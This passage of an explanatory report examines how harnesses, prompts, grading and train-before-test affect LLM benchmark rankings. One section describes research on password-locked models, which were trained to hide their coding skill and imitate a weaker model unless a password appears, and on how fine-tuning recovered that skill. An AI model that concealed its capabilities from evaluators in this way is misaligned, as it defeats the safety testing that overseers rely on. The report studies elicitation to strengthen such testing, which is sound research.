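| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Opus 4.8 led Gemini 3 Pro by 12.6 points when each ran in its developer's harness, but by only 0.2 when both ran in Terminus 2, a neutral harness. Results for some older models differed even more between harnesses. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in Codex CLI and 54.8% in Terminus 2. It beat Opus 4.6 by 7 points in the developers' harnesses and lost to it by 9 in Terminus 2. The tools may not be the whole cause. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page warns that some harnesses set or adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator cannot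 correct.

Laboratories also choose the harness when they report scores. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, and each company's figures put its own model ahead. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 and 84.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran both models in a small harness called mini-SWE-agent and reported about 81% for GPT-5.5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5. The official leaderboard lists two more scores for GPT-5.5, and the model's four results span about 10 points.

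Other studies have found that the harness makes little difference on average. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday computer tasks, and the harness averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. But effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In the Terminal-Bench table above, the developers' harnesses lead by only 1.4 points on average.

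Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran the same 80 private coding tasks in each developer's harness and in a neutral one, deepagents. Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in its own harness and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in its own and 54.4% in deepagents. In its own harness, Opus scored 9 points lower on repository tasks but 23.7 points higher on programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. On Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard, which covers bug fixes for its Business Central software, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were each tested in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, and each model's two scores were within 2 points of each other.

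A wide range of scores can be mostly noise. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran one model, Kimi K3, in 12 harness configurations, and success rates ranged from 50.0% to 66.7%. Each configuration had 30 trials, so the lowest and highest rates were 15 and 20 successes, a difference that chance could easily produce. Cost varied much more, from about $1 to $18 per task.

The harness may also matter less for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in Codex CLI on Snorkel AI's list and 87.27% in Terminus 2 in a test by Vals AI, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Harder tasks might still show a difference between harnesses, since at least one agent can solve each task in version 2.1 and the top scores are close together.

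Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page covers a harder version but lists each of its 23 models in only one harness. Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% in Codex. A company choosing between those two products can compare these scores directly, but they do not show how much of the 6.6-point lead comes from the model and how much from the harness. Adding the same AGENTS.md to both would not separate the two causes. Separating them would require running every model in every harness, with and without the guidance. SkillsBench comes closest, with three models in two harnesses each.

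## Whether one shared prompt suits every model

A benchmark that gives every model the same prompt relies on that prompt suiting all of them about equally well. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing an instruction could change both the scores and the ranking of models, and they called for tests that use many prompts. Later studies tried to measure how much the choice of prompt matters, mostly on question-answering tests and less often on code.

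### Six models under five prompts

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a testing framework from Stanford, usually gives every model on a benchmark the same simple prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared HELM's prompt with four alternatives built with DSPy, a software package for optimizing prompts. The study covered six models from 2024 and 2025 and seven benchmarks: GSM8K, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (reasoning questions from many subjects) and four medical tests. Most of the questions call for a multiple-choice or short answer, and none of the benchmarks tests code generation.

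The five methods were:

- **HELM baseline:** The prompt has instructions but no worked examples, and it doesn't ask for reasoning.
- **Zero-Shot Predict:** DSPy puts the same instructions into its own template, which adds 138 tokens.
- **Zero-Shot CoT:** The template also tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain of thought (CoT).
- **BFRS (Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search):** The model answers some training questions, and the software keeps its successful answers as candidate worked examples. The software then tries 16 random sets of up to three examples on separate validation questions and selects the set with the highest score.
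- **MIPROv2:** The software collects examples in a similar way, and a language model writes candidate instructions for the task. Over 13 trials, a statistical model uses the results so far to predict which combination of instructions and examples is worth trying next.

BFRS and MIPROv2 can produce a different prompt for each model, while the other three methods use the same prompt for all models. The table shows each model's average score across the seven benchmarks, in percent.

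| Method | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 70.9 | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 57.2 | 47.8 |
| Zero-Shot Predict | 73.2 | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 49.3 |
| Zero-Shot CoT | 72.7 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 |
| BFRS | 73.1 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 60.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 62.1 | 60.4 |

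Scores were about 6 points higher on average with the best method for each model than with HELM's prompt. The gains ranged from 2.3 points for o3-mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. The gap between the top two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shrank from 6 points to 3. On GPQA, their gap grew from 0.6 points to 4.3, but that is within the margin of error. The ranking of the six models changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

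When scores are averaged across benchmarks, however, the six models rank in the same order under all five methods. The choice of prompt affected a model's rank on a single benchmark much more than its overall rank. A coding benchmark for one library or language is a single benchmark, so its ranking probably depends more on the prompt than an overall ranking does.

Nearly all of the improvement came from asking for reasoning. The average score over all models and benchmarks was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 66.2% with the shared CoT prompt, and 66.3% with the optimizers. Tailoring the prompt to each model added only 0.1 points on average over the shared CoT prompt. These results are stronger evidence against HELM's particular prompt than against using one prompt for every model.

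On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, an identical prompt clearly created unequal conditions. With HELM's prompt, o3-mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. With the chain-of-thought prompt, o3-mini scored 34.2% and Claude 35.3%. The 13-point gap under HELM's prompt came from a missing instruction to work through the problem. As a reasoning model, o3-mini does this whether or not it is told to, but Claude apparently did so only when told.

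On GSM8K, two shared prompts produced opposite rankings. Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 2.9 points with HELM's prompt. Moving the same instructions into DSPy's template (Zero-Shot Predict) raised GPT-4o's score by 3.5 points and lowered Gemini's by 6.7, which put GPT-4o ahead. GPT-4o also led, by 6.5 points, when each model had its best prompt. A benchmark designer could reasonably have chosen either shared prompt and called it neutral.

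Tailoring the prompt to the model sometimes lowered scores. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with the prompt MIPROv2 produced for it, compared with 64.7% with HELM's prompt and 68.5% with the CoT prompt. The optimizer had only 35 training questions and 35 validation questions for this benchmark, too few to tell a good prompt from one that scored well by chance.

### The bias from picking the best prompt

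The optimizers never saw the test questions, but Aali and colleagues chose the best of the five methods for each model by its test score, which biases the results upward. If five prompts are equally good and their random errors are independent, the highest of the five scores averages 1.16 standard errors above the true value. That is 2.7 points for a model that solves about 60% of GPQA's 446 questions, and 6.5 points for a model that solves half of an 80-problem coding benchmark. The real bias is smaller because all five prompts face the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated.

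Selection can't explain most of the average gain, since the CoT prompt alone produced 5.7 of the 6 points and anyone could have chosen it in advance. Selection is a more serious problem for small changes in rank. On MMLU-Pro, for example, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with HELM's prompt but trailed it by 2.2 points when each model had its best prompt. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points.

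Picking each model's best prompt also favors models whose scores vary more. Suppose two models both average 60% over many prompts, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 points. With five prompts each, their best scores will be around 61% and 66%. If the variation comes from the prompts themselves, the second model can reach 66% with the right wording. If it is random error, the 5-point lead is not real. Only testing the chosen prompts on new problems can distinguish the two cases.

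### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Optimizers look for better prompts, but researchers can also make changes that shouldn't matter and see whether the scores move. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice tests in *Brittlebench*. They added typos and stray spaces, padded the question with quotation marks or blank lines, added a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the text. In 63% of cases, a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

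That figure counts any swap among six models, and some neighbors in the ranking were less than 2 points apart on average. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they could not tell how many swaps would occur if they reran the same prompt. The rank correlations are more informative. With no worked examples, the rankings before and after a change correlated between 0.63 (blank lines) and 0.91 (spaces around punctuation). With worked examples, the correlations were higher, between 0.74 and 0.97. Giving every model the same examples may therefore make a ranking somewhat less sensitive to the rest of the prompt.

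Paraphrasing, the change most like an ordinary choice by a benchmark designer, had little effect on most models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points on average, while GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost up to 5.7. Claude's lead over GPT-5 grew from 4.7 points with the original wording to 10.0 after GPT-4o changed the sentence structure.

Romanou and colleagues also measured what share of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They score each answer as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and split the variance of these scores in two:

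$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{variance between problems}}_{\text{some are harder}} + \underbrace{\text{average variance within a problem}}_{\text{wording changes the result}}$$

The second part made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A model's score can stay the same across wordings even when this share is large. Suppose a benchmark has three problems and two wordings. The model solves the first problem under both wordings, the second only under wording A, and the third only under wording B. It scores 67% either way, although wording accounts for three-quarters of the variance. A ranking changes only if the losses and gains fail to cancel for at least one model.

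### Results on code

Romanou and colleagues also tested two of the open-weight models on HumanEval. The table shows their scores in percent, without worked examples.

| HumanEval prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B | Llama's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6 | 37.2 | 10.4 |
| Padded with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines | 36.8 | 30.7 | 6.1 |
| With a persona, emotional phrase or added explanation | 40.2 | 17.8 | 22.4 |
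| With typos and other changes to words | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The scores in the last row collapsed because the models copied the damaged spelling into their programs, not because their reasoning failed. Code such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)` can't run. Benchmark designers don't usually scatter typos through their prompts, so this row matters little for equal context. Personas are common, though, and the additions in that group more than doubled the gap between the models. With 164 problems, each of these gaps has a margin of error of about 10 points, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

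The scores for the original prompt are more worrying than the changes. Giagnorio and colleagues had measured 89% for Qwen3 32B on nearly the same Python problems, more than 50 points higher. The difference probably comes from how the two setups present a problem and extract the program from the model's answer. If so, the standard HumanEval setup in a widely used testing framework failed to measure most of what this model could do.

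In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied tone by having a DeepSeek model rewrite each HumanEval problem 90 times, as if by programmers with different moods and personalities, such as a frustrated beginner or a calm senior architect. The rewrites were supposed to keep function names, types and requirements the same. Fourteen open models, mostly small and now old, each wrote 16 programs per prompt.

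In one analysis, the rewriting shifted pass rates by about 8 percentage points on average, and stronger rewriting had no greater effect than light rewriting. In another, the average shift was 20 to 24 points, depending on the model family. Ma and colleagues don't reconcile the two results. Models differed a lot in stability. On a scale where 1 means no change, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 0.97, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had the highest pass rate, scored between 0.58 and 0.66. Some of that difference is a floor effect, because a model that solves few problems has few successes to lose. Across all 14 models, stronger models tended to be less stable, but the correlation (−0.43) was not statistically significant. Ma and colleagues didn't report how often the rewriting changed the models' ranking.

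A third study, *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025), found almost no effect. Its benchmark has 50 contest problems from Codility, a company that runs programming tests. The study gave three models four versions of the prompt, which differed only in one sentence about what to prioritize. The table shows the average percentage of correctness tests that the models' programs passed.

| What the prompt emphasized | o4-mini (high) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
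|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem effectively | 96.0 | 93.6 | 72.1 |
| Correctness | 95.6 | 93.8 | 73.2 |
| Speed | 96.1 | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| Both | 94.7 | 92.8 | 72.6 |

The models rank in the same order in every row, with o4-mini leading Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.8 to 2.4 points. Claude Opus 4 responded most to the instructions. It passed 37.2% of the speed tests when the prompt asked for speed and 33.8% with the neutral prompt, but it remained far behind the other two. Meaden and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were minimal and that more elaborate ones might separate the models more.

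The three studies changed different things, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Adding one sentence about priorities leaves the problem statement and the answer format unchanged. A complete rewrite may alter a detail that the model relies on, and a new template can change whether the harness finds a program in the answer. Even if scores stay stable when the prompt is reworded, some models may still gain more than others from a manual.

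### Sensitive models or rigid scoring

The way testers grade answers may also make prompts seem to matter more than they do. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, an EMNLP paper, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, and graded most of the answers in two ways. The first was conventional grading, which either looks for an answer in a fixed form or ignores the written answer and checks which option the model rates as most probable. In the second, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

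On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's score under conventional grading ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open-weight models. Human graders largely agreed with the judge.

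Some of the losses in *Brittlebench* may have the same cause. Romanou and colleagues required each answer to appear inside a fixed tag. With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Guessing would score 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options, so many of this model's answers were probably missing or outside the tag.

The argument applies less clearly to code. Unit tests check what a program does regardless of how its text looks, which removes the most obvious kind of rigid grading. The nearest equivalent in the study by Hua and colleagues is MATH, a set of competition problems whose conventional grader uses algebra software to recognize equivalent answers. Rankings on MATH were equally stable with both kinds of grading (0.96). If code graded by tests behaves like MATH, its rankings should be fairly stable under paraphrase,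 as they were on COMPASS.

But coding benchmarks also have rigid steps. The harness must find the program in the answer, the tests may require a function name that the prompt doesn't mention, and EsoLang-Bench requires the output to match character for character. Mistral Medium 3.5's C# answers on DevBench probably failed at a step like these. Replacing the tests with a language-model judge would be a poor remedy, since DevBench's judge rated those same answers highly, and a lenient judge can overlook a misspelled variable that crashes the program. It makes more sense to keep the tests and separately count the answers that failed before any test ran.

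A model's overall score can also stay stable across prompts while its answers to individual problems change. Human graders checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH problems and reached the same verdict across all 12 prompts on only 68% of them. On the rest, whether the model succeeded depended on the wording. These changes mostly canceled out over the whole benchmark, but they are less likely to cancel out on a benchmark with a few dozen problems.

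### Models with a hidden ability

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true best score, so nobody can say how much of it a given prompt brings out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by training a model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with it.

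For code, they used a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and had it imitate Pythia-1B, a much smaller model that is poor at programming. They used only problems that GPT-4 could solve, taken from MBPP and from APPS, a collection of contest-style tasks. A tester who gave the locked and unlocked versions the same ordinary prompt would find a large gap between them. The locked model has the skill but does not use it, so the gap does not measure what the two could do with suitable elicitation.

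Fine-tuning the locked model on a few good solutions by GPT-4 recovered most of its coding performance. For tasks with long answers, such as programs, a single solution was often enough. One solution can't teach a model to program in general, so the training must have brought out an ability that was already there. Recovering most of the performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole program gives the model more information than a one-letter answer does, and is harder to memorize.

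The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but stayed below its own true level. When the researchers had no good solutions but could recognize one, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts, still recovered most of the coding ability.

In these experiments, the researchers trained the model on the examples rather than just showing them in the prompt. Every MMLU prompt already contained one correctly solved question, and Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the model to answer badly despite it. A model can therefore have an ability and still fail to show it when the shared prompt includes a worked example. The lock is artificial, though, and an ordinary model that does poorly with a certain format may be much easier to help.

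Under the study's definitions, a model "possesses" a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, and a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability itself. For translating single words from French, for example, a prompt may tell the model to act as a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. By this standard, a persona or a better answer format elicits what a model can already do. A manual for an unfamiliar programming language is closer to the dictionary, at least when the capability being tested is knowledge of that language.

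### One prompt for all or one for each

People who test models for dangerous abilities have a strong reason to look for each model's best score. If they underestimate a model, a developer may release a harmful model, and someone may later find the prompt the testers missed. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that major laboratories planned to use fine-tuning in such tests for this reason. Fairness between models matters less here because these tests measure what one model can do.

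A fixed prompt has advantages for comparing models on a leaderboard. HELM uses simple, generic prompts to encourage developers to build models that work without "model-specific incantations". A model that needs special wording is less useful to people who don't know the wording, so a low score with a plain prompt can be a fair result. But the same score is misleading for someone who will spend a week tuning prompts before using the model.

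A fixed prompt is also easier to reproduce, because anyone can publish it and run it on new models. A tailored prompt requires a new search for every model, and the result depends partly on luck. Aali and colleagues ran each search once, so their margins of error don't reflect the possibility that a second search would have found a better or worse prompt.

The cost of searching for a prompt depends heavily on the task. The most expensive search by Aali and colleagues cost less than $10, because the answers were under 200 tokens long. The worked examples that the optimizers selected then added about 1,800 tokens to every question, while the CoT prompt added 164. For coding agents, the search itself is expensive. BFRS may test 16 sets of examples on 100 validation questions, which takes 1,600 attempts. At the $1 to $18 per task that Runta recorded for Kimi K3, this would cost $1,600 to $28,800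 for a single model.

If each developer tunes the prompt for its own model, the comparison partly measures how much effort each developer put into tuning. Tuning the prompt for only one of the models is worse. On IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, optimizing the prompt with MIPROv2 raised Qwen3 4B's score to 78.8%, slightly above the 78.4% that HELM's public leaderboard lists for the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Nobody had optimized the prompt for DeepSeek-R1, so the similar scores are not evidence that the two models are equally capable.

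Testers can put equal effort into each model's prompt by running the same prompt search for every model, with the same budget and practice problems. The resulting prompts will differ, but others can inspect the shared procedure. Equal budgets do not guarantee that every model gets equally close to its best performance, as Llama's poor result on MMLU-Pro shows, though more practice problems would make such results rarer. Testers could instead give every model the same further training, but that changes the models themselves, not just their prompts.

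A benchmark that supplies a manual can give every model the same facts about the language and let the prompt search change only the order, layout, instructions and answer format. This would have helped in cases such as Llama-3.2-3B's trouble with inline examples. Designers would need practice problems that don't count toward the score, which is a burden for a benchmark with only 80 problems. They would also have to keep the search from adding hints, because an optimizer that writes its own instructions can easily include advice about how to solve the problems.

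Aali and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards report results for several prompts. They warn that their findings could encourage developers to game a leaderboard by optimizing prompts, unless its rules standardize the types of prompt allowed or require everyone to state how much they searched for better prompts.

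## Giving every model the same training before the test

Even a well-chosen prompt doesn't remove an advantage that a model may have gained from its training. Train-before-test is meant to remove that advantage by fine-tuning every model on the same data. The method comes from research on why newer models did so much better than older ones on two popular benchmarks.

### Training on the test task

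*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer data to pre-training or choose a data mixture because it raises benchmark scores. Neither practice requires test questions to leak, as contamination does. Training a model on thousands of short function-writing exercises counts as training on HumanEval's task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task legitimate and probably impossible to prevent, whereas researchers agree that training on test data is wrong.

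They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights on MMLU and GSM8K, with five worked examples in each prompt. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then. Models trained on more computing power (compute) also tend to score higher, so they separated the two effects by fitting

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

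Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is its pre-training compute, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and $c_e$ marks the compute at which models start to beat guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and *ϵ* is random error. *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal compute, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, even though every model had five worked examples.

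Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 math problems. The difference between newer and older models fell to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained the most, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than 10 points.

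Heavy fine-tuning could also hide real differences, so the researchers checked the method on a case with a known answer. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the test task and left the originals alone. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, an advantage that could only have come from the extra training. After both groups received the full fine-tuning, the difference was 0.6 points, which suggests the method removes such advantages. It did not make all models equal, since those with more pre-training compute still scored higher.

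Another experiment suggests that leaked questions were not the main reason for the newer models' lead. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally check which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format, newer and older models differed by about a point at most. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorizing the questions would have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at answering lettered questions, not necessarily more knowledgeable.

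These effects can change which model family looks best. At similar compute, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia before the extra training, but the three families performed about equally well after it. Individual models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16.

The adjustment works less well if the training data does not match the test. On MMLU-Pro, the same fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Most of the training questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. On a version of MMLU-Pro cut to four options per question, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not statistically significant. If a mismatch in the number of options matters this much, general Python exercises are unlikely to even out models' preparation for a library like ndonnx.

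### Train-before-test on 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models with up to 14 billion weights, all released before 2025. For each of 24 benchmarks, they did the following:

1. They took up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training set and set aside separate validation questions.
2. They fine-tuned every model on those examples for five passes, once at each of three learning rates, which control how much the weights change at each step.
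3. For each model, they kept the version that did best on the validation questions.
4. They tested that version on the benchmark's test questions, with no worked examples in the prompt.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. All of them trained on the same examples, but their learning rates could differ. The researchers also chose for each instruction-tuned model whether to format the text as a chat. The design therefore gives every model the same opportunity but not exactly the same treatment, similar to running the same prompt search for each one.

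To see whether benchmarks agree about which models are better, Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Two pairs are in the same order in both rankings (A above B and A above C) and one pair is reversed (B and C), so Kendall's τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

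The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically ranked 24% of the pairs of models in opposite orders before training and 12% after. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few factors that can reproduce most of a table of scores. If models that did well on one benchmark always did equally well on the rest, a single number per model would reproduce the whole table. One factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before training and 86% after, or 93% among the Qwen models alone. A model's value on this factor rises with its pre-training compute.

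### Consistency and validity

Agreement between benchmarks shows that the trained scores are consistent, but consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing. If a tester ignored the answers and ranked models by their number of weights, all 24 benchmarks would agree perfectly and none would measure what it claimed to. This is a real concern here, because the main factor follows compute so closely. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement was much lower:

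| Models compared | Average τ, no extra training | Average τ, after training |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2 billion weights | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Training improved agreement in every group, so the benefit does not come only from differences in model size. But a τ of 0.28 means two benchmarks put about 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. Most of the high overall agreement comes from distinguishing large models from small ones, which is rarely the hard part of choosing a model.

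Zhang and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the benchmarks. They measured perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, on documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen in training. Average agreement between the perplexity rankings and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74 when they fine-tuned the models for both kinds of test. For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning also predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the fine-tuning did not simply create the new order. This makes it more likely that the scores after fine-tuning reflect real differences between the models. It doesn't fully answer the concern about size, though, because larger models usually have better perplexity too.

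What the smaller factors represent is also open to dispute. Earlier researchers took them to be specific skills, such as coding, whereas Zhang and colleagues suggest that they mostly reflect exposure to particular benchmark tasks. Zhang's *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* compares ordinary testing to an exam for which some students happen to have taken the right courses. But students also learn real skills in their courses. If one developer taught its model a lot of mathematics, that model would really be better at mathematics than the others until they caught up through fine-tuning. Zhang describes the cause of the smaller factors as an open question.

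The choice of benchmarks may also have raised agreement somewhat. The researchers left out five benchmarks on which more than 20% of the models, mostly very small ones, failed to improve with fine-tuning. The experiment with deliberately trained copies is better evidence of validity than the rise in τ, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

### Whether worked examples can replace training

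Few-shot prompting takes far less compute than fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues tested it as a substitute. They gave all 61 models five worked examples for each of the 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings again.

| Preparation | Average τ, all 24 benchmarks | Average τ, 10 benchmarks with the most test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 0.61 | 0.63 |
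| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Across all the benchmarks, the examples improved agreement a little over a third as much as fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning led to better agreement than the examples for 89% of benchmark pairs. The results were similar on benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, so small test sets don't explain why the examples fell short. The examples raised average agreement with the other benchmarks from 0.23 to 0.44 for NQ-Open, but only from 0.47 to 0.49 for SciQ, a set of science questions.

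Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call few-shot prompting "a weaker form of adaptation". Their results fit this description, since newer models kept a large lead with five examples in the prompt. But the study did not include the same comparison without examples, so it does not show how much the examples helped.

Fine-tuning usually benefits from far more data than prompting does, but it can also get more out of the same examples. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports an experiment that temporarily updated a model's weights using the worked examples for each task. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, this raised accuracy with ten examples from 50.5% to 57.8%. A model can therefore fail to learn everything it could from the examples in its prompt.

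These studies did not put a manual in the prompt. In most of their benchmarks, the language is ordinary English and the examples mainly show how to answer. A manual for a new programming language also supplies facts that a model may lack, so its effect on rankings could be larger or smaller than the effect of five examples.

### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Fine-tuning needs suitable training data, and the choice of data can change scores considerably. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) fine-tuned one small math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Because the experiment used only one model, it doesn't show whether the choice of data would also change rankings. A dataset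 that lowers every model's score equally leaves their order unchanged.

Their alternative, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, needs only one question with a known answer. In the first stage, the model answers that question many times, and training rewards the correct attempts, which teaches the model the format of the task. The second stage uses the benchmark's own questions without their answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. If 20 of the 32 attempts give 12, those 20 earn the reward. The method works as long as the most common answer is right often enough.

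The first stage can be essential. Wang and Heckel skipped it for one model on a benchmark of clinical cases, and the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Always giving the same answer guarantees a perfect majority, so the model received full rewards even though its accuracy was only 25%.

The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. In previously published scores, these versions led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After the method was applied to every model, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the versions. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from greater familiarity with the task, not better reasoning.

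Part of the drop may simply reflect different test conditions. The published scores came from several papers, each with its own conditions, while the new scores all came from one setup. The Llama results show how large this problem could be. On MATH500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model had a published score of 0.6%, compared with 50.0% for a version with further training. After the alignment, the base model scored 40.5% and the other version 46.3%. A base model that goes from almost zero to 40% after seeing the answer to at most one question could probably already do a good deal of mathematics. But the other version's score fell by almost 4 points, which suggests that the test conditions differed as well.

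DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead after the alignment. DeepSeek made it by training a smaller model on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher model can add reasoning ability that familiarity with a task does not. The remaining lead also counters the objection that their method makes all models look alike. The true lead may be larger, because Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens and R1-style reasoning tends to be long.

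Training on the test questions, even without the answers, could raise scores through memorization. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Each model scored nearly the same on the two halves, so memorizing particular questions does not explain the gains.

Reinforcement learning also took less time than supervised fine-tuning in a trial with a very small model on GSM8K. Ordinary testing took 19 minutes. Testing took 6.6 times as long with reinforcement learning and 32 times as long with supervised fine-tuning. The comparison depends on the amount of training data, which was very large for supervised fine-tuning.

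### Applying the method to code

None of these studies tested code generation. Of the 24 benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, only GSM8K and NQ-Open require the model to write out an answer, and most of the others are multiple-choice. Writing a program takes many connected steps, and a few hours of fine-tuning might not prepare models for that as evenly as for multiple-choice questions.

Wang and Heckel acknowledge that majority voting is poorly suited to code. Correct programs vary so much that there may be no most common answer. Comparing the programs' outputs would help, but several programs can share the same mistake. Testers could instead reward programs for passing unit tests, but they would need separate practice problems with their own tests to keep the benchmark's tests hidden.

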